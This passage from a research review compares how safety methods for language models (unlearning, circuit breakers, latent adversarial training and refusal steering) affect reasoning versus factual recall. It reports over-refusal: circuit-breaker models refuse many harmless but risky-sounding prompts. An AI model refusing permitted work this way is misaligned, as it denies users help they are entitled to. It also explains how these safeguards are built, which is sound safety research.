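| Model and method | Traces that leak | MMLU | Mean reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5% | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| 8B, traces unlearned, no LIMO | 1.0% | 45.6% | 0.0% |
| 8B, traces unlearned, with LIMO | 1.0% | 46.4% | 52.6% |
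| 14B, original | 86.5% | 73.4% | 65.7% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 68.2% | 48.9% |
| 14B, traces unlearned, no LIMO | 0.8% | 68.2% | 16.9% |
| 14B, traces unlearned, with LIMO | 0.0% | 68.4% | 63.0% |

Without the mathematical traces, the 8B model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. One of these was GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score 25% and the model was failing to give usable answers at all. With the traces, its reasoning score was almost the same as the original model's. MMLU scores barely differed between the two versions, so checking only MMLU would have missed the loss of reasoning.

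Raising the weight on the protective LIMO term from 0.25 to 1 increased the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%. Raising the weight on trace unlearning too far lowered the score.

This suggests that a modification spares the abilities its retain set covers. Ordinary RMU uses WikiText as its retain set, which contains encyclopedia prose but no long derivations, so nothing in the method preserves the model's ability to carry them out. If so, reasoning suffers more than recall partly because of the retain set researchers chose, and a different one could remove or reverse the difference.

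The experiment supports a narrower claim, though. Trace unlearning targets text written as reasoning traces. The hazardous traces were all about biology, but with no other traces to contrast them with, the model apparently learned to scramble reasoning traces in general. Adding LIMO to the retain set gave it examples of traces to preserve. The 8B model kept its MATH-500 score under plain RMU with only WikiText as retain data, so a lack of reasoning traces in the retain set isn't enough by itself to cause damage. The missing experiment is plain RMU on the 14B model with LIMO added and no trace unlearning. If that restored the 20 points lost on MATH-500, the retain set would explain the damage from plain RMU too.

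Another variant provides tentative evidence that penalizing the form of reasoning in biology can also harm mathematics without reducing multiple-choice knowledge. It added a penalty on words such as "wait" and "but" when the model reasoned about hazardous text. MATH-500 scores fell by about six more points in both models, while MMLU scores rose slightly.

The retain set apparently doesn't need to cover every subject in which the model reasons. LIMO consists of mathematics, yet the 8B model's score on GPQA's science questions ended at 40.4%, slightly above where it started. But retaining LIMO's reasoning traces didn't protect the MMLU score, which stayed about seven points down.

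### Tests of the explanation by others

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, tested how the choice of retain set, the data used to preserve knowledge during unlearning, affects factual recall rather than reasoning. They taught Llama-2-7B facts about invented writers, then made it forget private details such as home addresses while trying to keep public ones such as awards. They combined gradient ascent on the private facts with ordinary training on the retain set. When the retain set held public facts about the writers, the model still answered 66.0% of the public questions. When it held material from other domains, the model answered only 2.4%. The average over five general benchmarks was 41.5% in both cases, so it did not reveal the nearly total loss of public facts in the second case.

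The same contrast appeared for copyrighted books (63.6% against 0.7%) and in a Qwen model (57.1% against 0.2%). These results are good evidence for coverage, and they show that unprotected recall can collapse as badly as reasoning.

Coverage didn't always work, however. When Tian and colleagues also tried a retain loss that penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities, the right retain set preserved 64.1% of the permitted answers about books but only 2.3% of those about authors. They argue that the ascent-and-training method erases the neighboring facts and then teaches them again, so some of the apparent protection may be relearning. When they put an ordinary instruction beginning "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, the model's performance dropped sharply and it produced nonsense, which shouldn't have happened if the knowledge had never been disturbed.

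The results in *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are harder for the explanation to account for. *GUARD* compared several unlearning methods on the same 8B R1-Distill model that Wang, Fan and colleagues had used. The forget set came from harmful STAR-1 requests. The retain set was SQuAD, which consists of short questions about passages and so contained no mathematics. BBH in the table is a collection of difficult tasks, many of which take several steps.

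| Method | Average safety | MMLU | MATH-500 | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 55% | 55% | 52% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent | 53% | 50% | 48% | 22% | 22% |
| Ascent, with training on retain set | 47% | 51% | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| Ascent, with penalty on changed outputs | 50% | 52% | 50% | 21% | 22% |
| Training towards refusals | 70% | 51% | 50% | 26% | 27% |
| GUARD | 96% | 53% | 54% | 56% | 33% |

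Mathematics scores stayed high without any coverage. After correction for guessing, the first four methods kept 83% to 90% of the MMLU score and 87% to 95% of the MATH-500 score, but the BBH score roughly halved and the GPQA score fell to about the level of guessing. This uneven damage doesn't fit a general loss of reasoning, which should have shown up in competition mathematics first.

The pattern also changed with the forget set. When Yan and colleagues made the model forget facts about fictional authors, gradient ascent lowered MATH-500 scores from 55% to 42%, but BBH only from 52% to 46% and GPQA by only one point. The damage thus depends on how broadly an update affects the model as well as on what the retain set protects. A developer can use the retain set to identify which skills have some protection, but not which of the others are at risk.

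These figures should be read with caution. The model scored 55% on MATH-500 before unlearning, compared with 86% in the earlier study, so the two teams must have tested it quite differently. Yan and colleagues also list the same three reasoning scores for R2MU (47%, 40% and 30%) under both forget sets. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match on all three, so the paper probably reports one set of results twice.

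GUARD fits the coverage idea better. It rewrites each harmful trace to move off the subject without being cut short. It then trains the model on these traces and an equal number of retain-set examples, each consisting of a question and the model's own complete trace and answer. Every retain example therefore demonstrates thinking and then answering, even though none is about mathematics. This resembles the finding by Xie, Huang and colleagues that refusal training did less harm when the examples were in the model's own words.

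### Reasoning outside mathematics

R2MU's models score well on mathematics but can reason badly elsewhere. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R2MU to questions about fictional authors, and reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of the forget-set prompts. The model repeated words in loops and never closed its trace or gave an answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues' own examples look similar, with traces like "wait, no, no, what is it?" on questions about viruses.

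That could count as success, since the model is supposed to fail there. But a harmless question about viruses can look much like a dangerous one, and the study did not test whether the unlearned model could still work through an ordinary immunology problem. Its reasoning tests were mathematics and a mixed set of hard science questions. Maccoby and Wang avoid the collapse without changing the weights. Their system checks each sentence of the reasoning trace for forbidden information, cuts the trace at the first leak, and inserts a trained vector that leads the model to a normal "I don't know".

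Models that work with images have the same difficulty. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a test from profiles that combine a picture with facts about a person. After unlearning, a second model judges whether the reasoning about people who were not forgotten is valid and supported by the profile, using the majority of three votes on each case. A separate measure counts reasoning traces that reveal forgotten facts, either literally or by implication, as when "Tokyo" reveals that someone lives in Japan.

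Methods designed for ordinary image models left a lot of leakage in the traces, while those designed for text reasoning models stopped the leaks but seriously damaged the reasoning. The retain-set explanation would predict this damage if a method's protective examples are all written mathematics, as R2MU's are. Still, the test is weak evidence about long derivations, because it measures whether a chain of thought is sound and well supported, and many of its chains may be short. As a remedy, Li, Yao and colleagues propose steering activations during use while avoiding a set of directions associated with step-by-step answers.

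One result clearly goes against the idea that complicated knowledge is more fragile. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) sorted facts by whether the question asks who, what, when, where or why. About 44% of the "why" facts involve a chain of several links, compared with at most 2% of the rest. Of the answers the models were supposed to keep, the "why" answers survived gradient ascent best. A small Llama model still gave 78% of them, against 41% to 59% for the other four types, and a small Gemma model gave 70%, against 24% to 59%.

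Incomplete forgetting, the explanation Yagnik and colleagues give, can't fully explain this. They argue that the Llama model kept the other "why" facts because it had forgotten only 44% of those it was meant to lose. But it had forgotten a similar share of the "what" facts, 48%, and still kept only 59% of the "what" answers it should have retained. With 100 questions of each type, the 19-point gap in retention between "what" and "why" is unlikely to be chance.

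But a model can recite a stored explanation, even one with several parts, without multi-step reasoning. The researchers had trained the models on these answers, which average 40 tokens. The ranking of answer types also changed with the method. Under MAAT, the researchers' own technique, "why" answers survived least well of the five types in the Llama model, at 65%. The result is best read as a warning against substituting complicated facts for reasoning problems.

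### Damage near the target

Overlap in subject matter is a more obvious cause of the loss on MMLU than any damage to reasoning. MMLU includes virology and computer security, which are closely related to the knowledge that developers want to erase.

Li, Pan and colleagues measured this by subject, using contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), a close relative of RMU. CUT takes a model's activations for "You are a novice at" some dangerous skill and subtracts its activations for "You are an expert at" it. Training then moves the activations for hazardous text in the resulting direction. RMU uses a random direction instead. The retain set was again WikiText. The shares are corrected for guessing.

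| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Share retained | Yi-34B | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | Below 0% | 56.6% → 27.7% | 9% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 66% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 36% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 88% | 67.0% → 52.0% | 64% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 98% | 88.2% → 81.9% | 90% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 96% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 92% |

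Both models lost virology completely, though MMLU's questions on it are introductory and most would be no use to an attacker. College biology scores barely fell. The overall score dropped by only 1.5 points, which doesn't show that an entire subject was lost. It's hard to say how much of the damage is lost recall, since Yi-34B also dropped 15 points on college computer science, which includes questions that require reasoning.

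However, closeness to the target explains only part of the damage. The four subjects, which have 510 questions in total, account for about a third of the correct answers that Zephyr lost across MMLU and about a fifth of those that Yi lost. Some of the other losses may have been in medical subjects. The 8B model lost seven points under RMU. Even if it had answered all 510 questions correctly before unlearning and could only guess afterwards, its MMLU score would have fallen by only 2.7 points. Damage to these four subjects therefore can't fully explain the 8B result, in which recall suffered more than reasoning.

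To improve the retain set, Li, Pan and colleagues collected harmless biology papers and programming material, but they found that CUT worked better without them. When the retain set was too similar to the forget set, the model started to relearn what it was supposed to lose. This conflict affects recall more than mathematics, because a developer can add algebra to the retain set without restoring hazardous knowledge, but can't add much virology. If developers start to protect reasoning traces routinely, the lasting damage from unlearning hazardous knowledge may well be to recall.

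LLMU, a less precise method in the same study, combines gradient ascent with training on random answers. It left Zephyr with 60% of its corrected MMLU score but reduced the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. CUT reduced the MT-Bench score only to 7.20. The study didn't include a dedicated test of worked mathematics for any of these models, so it doesn't show whether CUT spared multi-step reasoning.

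### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Instead of modifying a trained model, developers could filter hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns them. Li, Pan and colleagues object that users could add the knowledge back with further training, and that most people who use a model have no say in its training data. The first objection also applies to unlearning. When the researchers trained a CUT-modified model further on harmless computing text, its score on the hazardous cybersecurity questions recovered.

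Filtering training data should have different side effects. It doesn't push the model's activations towards noise, so there is no such disruption to spread from biology traces to algebra. The model can still miss neighboring facts if a crude filter removes basic virology along with the dangerous kind. Its reasoning should suffer only to the extent that the removed documents would have helped it learn to reason. That loss is probably small for papers on pathogens but could be larger for tutorials on finding software flaws, which work through code one step at a time.

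## Do circuit breakers and latent adversarial training lower reasoning scores?

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extends RMU into a family of defenses against harmful output in general, called circuit breakers. RMU is the unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards noise. Refusal training teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal, but if a prompt gets the model past that beginning, little stops it from completing a harmful answer. A circuit breaker can act at any point in the answer. Once the activations start to resemble those behind harmful text, it diverts them, and the output turns into a refusal or nonsense.

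Like circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) works on the model's activations. It perturbs them during training so that the model learns to refuse anyway. The model uses the same activations to do arithmetic, so either method could plausibly damage reasoning.

### How representation rerouting works

Representation rerouting, the main kind of circuit breaker, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set holds harmful requests and answers that an uncensored language model wrote. The retain set holds ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Because Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, Zou and colleagues kept only the harmful answers in its circuit breaker set and added refusals to its retain set.

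Training compares two copies of the model, the frozen original and one with trainable adapters. Let h₀ be the original's activations at a chosen layer and h the trained copy's activations for the same text. For harmful text, the loss is

ℓ_break = max(0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations. It is 1 at the start, when the copies are identical, and 0 when the activations are at right angles. Training lowers the cosine to 0, and the max keeps the loss from rewarding any further decrease. Later layers then receive little of the information they need to continue the harmful answer. For the retain set, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, so any change from the original activations raises it.

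The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

α [(1 − t/2T) ℓ_break + (t/2T) ℓ_retain],

where α is a constant. At first almost all the weight is on breaking, and by the last step the two losses count equally. The method thus disrupts the model first and protects its ordinary behavior more and more as training goes on.

Zou and colleagues trained for only 150 steps in batches of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They applied the breaking loss at layers 10 and 20 and added low-rank adapters to every linear module in layers 0 to 20, so the last 11 of the models' 32 layers kept their original weights.

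The side effects depend on the training target. When the researchers replaced the right-angle target with RMU's random vector, training failed on Llama-3. It worked on Mistral, but the score on MT-Bench, the test of open-ended conversation, was 7.1 instead of 7.5.

### Almost no loss on either kind of test

Zou and colleagues tested two chat models on six benchmarks before and after adding circuit breakers.

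| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6% → 65.0% | 59.1% → 58.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 62.0% → 61.4% | 62.3% → 62.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 78.6% → 76.8% | 84.8% → 82.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7% → 51.7% | 66.8% → 67.0% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% → 76.7% | 76.8% → 77.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.6% → 78.5% | 42.9% → 44.1% |

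Neither Llama-3 nor Mistral lost more on reasoning than on factual recall. After correction for guessing, Llama-3 kept 99% of its MMLU score and 100% of its GSM8K score, and Mistral kept 99% and 103%. Mistral's gain on GSM8K is about 16 problems out of 1,319, which is well within noise. The only notable losses were about two points on HellaSwag, which tests neither factual recall nor multi-step reasoning.

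A third model, Cygnet, combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling Llama-3's activations. It scored 81.0% on GSM8K, higher than the original Llama-3, but any of these methods could have caused the gain.

### A large loss that is probably a copying error

The DeepRefusal study, discussed earlier, reports very different results. Xie and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 75.44% to 42.84% and its MMLU score from 63.82% to 58.82%. If correct, this would be one of the clearest cases of the asymmetry, since the model kept 87% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 57% of its GSM8K score. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to produce nonsense, because suppressing harmful activations can also disrupt ordinary language.

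But the same table gives the same two scores, 58.82% on MMLU and 42.84% on GSM8K, for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because two different models would have had to solve the same number of GSM8K problems, 565, and also match on MMLU to a hundredth of a point.

The numbers almost certainly belong to Mistral. Compared with Mistral's starting scores of 59.00% on MMLU and 41.70% on GSM8K, they show a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 1.1, nearly the same as the loss of 0.2 and gain of 1.2 that Zou and colleagues had found. The nonsense explanation also fits poorly with Llama-3's MT-Bench score, which differs between the two rows and so is probably Llama-3's own. That score dropped only from 6.89 to 6.79, but a model that wrote enough nonsense to fail more than half of its GSM8K problems should have done much worse in conversation.

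### What other groups found

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained circuit breakers into three models using harmful multi-turn conversations. The table shows their results beside those for the other three models that Xie and colleagues tested. The shares are corrected for guessing.

| Tested by | Model | MMLU | Share retained | GSM8K | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 68.30% → 67.66% | 99% | 79.08% → 78.47% | 99% |
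| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.26% → 74.21% | 100% | 80.67% → 80.36% | 100% |
| Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 59.98% → 59.91% | 100% | 45.34% → 46.63% | 103% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 46.38% → 46.29% | 100% | 22.97% → 23.58% | 103% |
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 59.00% → 58.82% | 99% | 41.70% → 42.84% | 103% |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 50.20% → 50.04% | 99% | 27.90% → 26.31% | 94% |

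Gemma solved about 21 fewer GSM8K problems, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Nothing else in the table suggests that reasoning suffered, and the Llama-3 result contradicts the 33-point loss.

Results could depend on which version of Llama-3 a study tests, because Zou and colleagues released both a finished model and the recipe for training it. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released model scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.44 for the original Llama-3, while a model retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 below the original. It is odd for safety training to raise a score that much, and the cause is unknown. The original Llama-3 graded the answers, which may have contributed to the gain.

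*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) covers both versions and finds no such gain with GPT-4 as the judge. On GSM8K, the original Llama-3 scored 74.5%, the released circuit-breaker model 74.5% and a retrained one 76.0%. Both circuit-breaker models lost less than 0.2 points on MMLU. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, so the sample was probably only 200 problems, too few to detect a small loss. But a 33-point loss would have been obvious. It would also have lowered the average over all eight capability tests by about four points, and that average fell by less than one.

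The experiment by Lu and colleagues also adds to the mixed evidence on refusal training. With harmful conversations from the same source, plain refusal training lowered GSM8K scores by 2.9 points in Llama-3, 4.3 in Qwen and 3.8 in Mistral. MMLU barely changed in the first two and fell by one point in Mistral. The larger drop on GSM8K in all three models fits the claimed asymmetry, but no model showed this pattern after circuit breakers. This counts against the idea that any training against harmful answers must weaken reasoning. The retain loss may partly explain the difference, because it limits changes to the activations for ordinary text at the layers where circuit breakers intervene.

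The main drawback of circuit breakers is over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found that, on one set of harmless prompts that sound risky, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 8% to 36% in Llama-3, from 2% to 34% in Qwen and from 4% to 55% in Mistral. They argue that the method disturbs the activations for these prompts because those activations lie close to the ones for harmful prompts. Their own version adds a loss that pushes the two groups of activations apart. It lowered the refusal rates to between 5% and 10%, and GSM8K scores stayed within half a point of the original models' scores.

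Over-refusal can also differ greatly between models with nearly equal test scores. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, the original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. The retrained circuit-breaker model answered 89.2%, while the released one answered only 52.4%.

This limits what we can conclude from GSM8K. Its problems are about topics such as shopping and travel times, which don't resemble anything in a circuit breaker set. A calculation of a safe drug dose might resemble something in that set, and the model could then stop halfway through a derivation it is able to finish. None of these studies tested worked problems on sensitive but legitimate subjects.

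### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model to resist them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same with changes to the model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that searches for changes that produce specific harmful answers.

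Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. Let f be the part of the model that turns the request into activations and g the part that turns activations into output. The method first looks for a disturbance δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible,

min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the usual loss for predicting a text and ε limits the size of the disturbance. To find δ, the software takes repeated small steps and shrinks the result whenever it exceeds the limit. The method then leaves the disturbance in place and adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal likely, which means lowering L(g(f(x) + δ), y). After many rounds, the model should refuse even when its activations are in the worst state within the limit.

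In the experiments on harmful requests, the researchers disturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the tokens of the request. They also disturbed the embeddings that enter the first layer. To protect ordinary behavior in Llama-3, they penalized changes in its output probabilities on UltraChat conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects of latent adversarial training as minimal. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to an average of 61.3% over three training runs, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Plain refusal training left it at 63.9%, so the loss probably came from the disturbances added during training. Performance on short conversations and harmless requests barely changed. The researchers did not test mathematics, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning got worse.

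Xie and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-3-8B and found that it lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.82% to 61.94% and its GSM8K score from 75.44% to 60.42%. The model kept 95% of its MMLU score after correction for guessing, but only 80% of its GSM8K score. It solved about 198 fewer GSM8K problems, far too many to be explained by chance. This result is some of the strongest evidence that safety modifications can damage reasoning more than recall.

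Over-refusal is unlikely to explain the LAT model's lower GSM8K score, although a refusal on GSM8K counts as a wrong answer. The LAT model refused 28.5% of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals. The model with plain refusal training refused 39.5% of them, yet it scored ten points higher on GSM8K.

The small loss on MMLU agrees with what Sheshadri and colleagues measured, which is some reassurance that the test was sound. The loss on GSM8K has no similar confirmation. It was measured on one model in one study, and it appears in the same table as the probable copying error. The LAT scores don't match any other row, so there is no specific reason to doubt them, but a second group should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

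Circuit breakers and LAT both used UltraChat to protect ordinary behavior, but only LAT lowered GSM8K scores. If that result holds, the content of the retain set can't fully explain it. Two possible explanations remain untested. One is that circuit breakers hold the activations themselves in place, while LAT protects only the final output probabilities. The other is that training a model to ignore disturbances makes it less sensitive to small differences in its activations, including those that distinguish one intermediate result from another.

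### No tests on reasoning models

No published study appears to have measured how either defense affects a reasoning model. *UpSafe°C* (2025) comes close. It compares its method with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, but with two other defenses, SafePath and SafeKey, on the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The good results for circuit breakers therefore come from chat models with seven or eight billion weights, solving problems that take two to eight steps. They may not carry over to reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. A developer who wanted to interrupt harmful thinking as well as harmful answers would probably add harmful reasoning traces to the circuit breaker set. The retain data from UltraChat contains ordinary chat answers, with no long harmless traces to balance the harmful ones. The trace-unlearning experiment by Wang, Fan and colleagues had a similar imbalance until they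 added worked mathematics to the retain set. Adding it would be a sensible precaution for circuit breakers too.

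## What does steering do to recall and to reasoning?

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training build a defense into the weights, so developers set its strength during training. Steering acts only while the model runs, so developers can strengthen, weaken or switch it off at any time. Researchers can also increase it in small steps and measure recall and reasoning at each step.

### Adding a vector or holding a feature

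The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. Researchers commonly find a refusal direction by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to h makes the model more likely to refuse.

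A sparse autoencoder offers another way to choose the direction. It is a small network that rewrites h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and some features switch on for a recognizable topic or behavior. To steer, the software overwrites one number zᵢ with a fixed value c before rebuilding. The rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, plus a constant. If the software also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, everything else cancels, leaving

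h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of the chosen feature. Holding a feature at a fixed value is therefore vector steering with a strength that varies from token to token. When c is high, the push is largest where the feature is off.

A refusal feature should be close to zero in a harmless question about apples, so an always-on intervention changes the activations by nearly the maximum amount at every token. The model processes the question and writes each step of the solution with these altered activations. A one-letter answer can also go wrong, because the intervention affects how the model processes the question, but the model has only one short answer to get right.

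### More points lost in mathematics, a larger share lost on MMLU

The most detailed test comes from O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. To find refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then held each feature's activation at 12 while the model answered 250 prompts, and chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

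The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised requests. The shares are corrected for guessing.

| Feature held at | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | Share retained | GSM8K | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | | 82.5% | |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 77% | 70.0% | 85% |
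| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 25% | 35.6% | 43% |

After correction, MMLU lost 75% of its score at the higher setting and GSM8K lost 57%, the opposite of the claimed asymmetry. The raw point losses seem to support the claim, because GSM8K lost more points at both settings, 47 against MMLU's 33 at the higher one.

The steered model scored lower because it gave wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. Although it refused many safe prompts, O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals of benchmark questions. On one GSM8K problem about a building with 120 apartments, a quarter of them empty, it answered 270 instead of 30. The autoencoder itself didn't cause the losses either, since running it without holding any feature left MMLU at 66.5% and GSM8K at 85.7%.

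Steering can also do damage when the feature is unrelated to refusal. When the researchers amplified a feature related to Western philosophy, scores could fall even further. The model also brought philosophy into unrelated answers, crediting the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that strong, constant steering does harm whatever the feature's subject, though a refusal feature may also serve other functions in the model.

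### Did Phi-3 Mini forget facts?

The larger drop on MMLU is not good evidence of a larger loss of recall. The steered model chose option C far more often than the others, although the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the options. A model can recall a fact and still answer incorrectly if it is biased towards C.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the refusal feature's natural value instead of holding it at a fixed value. With a factor of 1,000, Phi-3 Mini scored 0.26% on MMLU and 18.8% on GSM8K. The MMLU score is far below what guessing would give, so the model had mostly stopped giving a valid letter. The evaluation took answers from the model's text and counted any in the wrong form as errors.

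The results by subject are also evidence against a simple loss of facts. This table compares the original and steered models on selected MMLU subjects. The mathematics row combines 848 questions from elementary, high-school and college mathematics and abstract algebra.

| MMLU subject | Before | After | Points lost | Share retained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school world history | 81.4% | 27.0% | 54.4 | 4% |
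| Professional medicine | 73.5% | 26.1% | 47.4 | 2% |
| High-school geography | 81.8% | 40.4% | 41.4 | 27% |
| Formal logic | 55.6% | 27.0% | 28.6 | 6% |
| Miscellaneous | 79.6% | 57.1% | 22.5 | 59% |
| Anatomy | 63.0% | 50.4% | 12.6 | 67% |
| Mathematics | 43.8% | 32.5% | 11.2 | 40% |

After steering, the miscellaneous section, which is largely trivia, kept 59% of its score and anatomy kept 67%, which suggests that steering did not mainly damage recall. World history and professional medicine scores fell almost to the level of guessing. Questions in those two sections often include a long historical passage or a patient's case, so the model may have had trouble with long questions rather than with stored facts.

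Mathematics kept a smaller share than trivia, even though both used the same four-option format. Formal logic did much worse, though it has only 126 questions. This comparison slightly supports the original claim, while the overall MMLU and GSM8K scores suggest the opposite. It still isn't a proper test of multi-step reasoning, because the prompt required a letter with no working.

### The strength of steering can reverse the result

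O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and tested more steering settings. The scale differs between models, so steering at 3 in Llama isn't necessarily weaker than steering at 10 in Phi-3 Mini.

| Feature held at | Unsafe prompts refused | MMLU | Share retained | GSM8K | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 59.8% | 68.0% | | 78.9% | |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 97% | 83.9% | 106% |
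| 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 89% | 76.6% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 79% | 60.7% | 77% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 65% | 7.1% | 9% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 35% | 0.4% | Under 1% |

At low steering strength, the model's MMLU score falls and its GSM8K score improves. At 2.5, it keeps nearly equal shares of its unsteered scores on the two benchmarks. At 3.0, it still keeps about two thirds of its MMLU score but solves almost no GSM8K problems. A study that tested only one strength could have reported any of these three patterns. Steering with a second refusal feature gave similar results, and at 2.5 the model kept 86% of its MMLU score and 49% of its GSM8K score.

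The increase from 2.0 to 3.0 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only six points and lowered the GSM8K score by 70.

Refusals probably don't explain the collapse, because the model refused only 16% of safe Wild Guard prompts at 3.0. It could still follow instructions for short answers, since it scored 60.3% on TruthfulQA, compared with 68.7% without steering. It failed only on the test that required a written solution. This could mean that it lost multi-step reasoning, but it might instead be unable to keep any long text coherent, or it might reason correctly and never state the final number. Distinguishing these explanations would require reading the solutions.

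Phi-3 Mini shows no such reversal. When O'Brien and colleagues held two refusal features at 6, the model kept 84% of its MMLU score and 99% of its GSM8K score. With both features at 12, MMLU fell to 26.0%, which is about chance, and GSM8K fell to 8.3%. MMLU kept the smaller share each time. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the steering strength, and two small models are too few to show which pattern is typical.

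### Later studies rarely test mathematics

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion. They wanted to counter system prompts (hidden instructions from whoever deploys the model) that told it to conceal its mistakes or be dismissive. Adding a fixed vector for honesty lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.2% by about 13 points, and adding one for compassion lowered it by about 7. They describe MMLU as the benchmark most sensitive to steering.

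The other two benchmarks were MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the steered model's open-ended answers with the unsteered model's. Neither is a dedicated mathematics test, so the result doesn't show that recall is more fragile than reasoning. Sensitivity is also hard to compare across an accuracy, a grade out of 10 and a win rate.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite finding, that steering hardly affects recall. The researchers steered six chat models towards or away from traits such as self-awareness. The vectors weren't meant to make the models safer, but the method was ordinary vector steering. Li and colleagues describe scores on MMLU and TriviaQA as virtually unchanged. TriviaQA scores moved by at most 3.7 points, but MMLU scores moved by as much as 12.3.

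The most useful result comes from Llama-2-7B, where steering away from self-awareness lowered the MMLU score from 59.6% to 51.1% but TriviaQA only from 47.0% to 46.1%. After correcting for guessing, the model kept 75% of its original MMLU score. It could still recall facts nearly as well without answer options, but did worse at picking them from a list. This supports the suspicion that steering can hurt multiple-choice performance without erasing knowledge.

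The other models provide less evidence. In all four Qwen models, TriviaQA scores stayed identical to a tenth of a point under every vector, even though MMLU scores changed, so the steering may not have been applied during the TriviaQA test. The 12.3-point change was a gain in Qwen2.5-7B, from an unsteered score of 46.1%. Lu and colleagues measured 74.3% for the same model in their circuit-breaker study, so many of the unsteered model's wrong answers probably had causes other than missing knowledge. Gemma-7B scored 22.0% throughout, which is below chance. The study included no mathematics, so it provides no evidence about how steering affects reasoning.

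In a third study, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to favor reasoning over facts, so that models would judge whether an argument is valid even when its conclusion is absurd, such as dolphins living in the desert. They trained small networks to predict what the model's activations would be if letters replaced the nouns, then blended those predictions into its actual activations. Across six models, an accuracy score that penalizes reliance on plausibility rose from 58.1 to 97.0 on English arguments.

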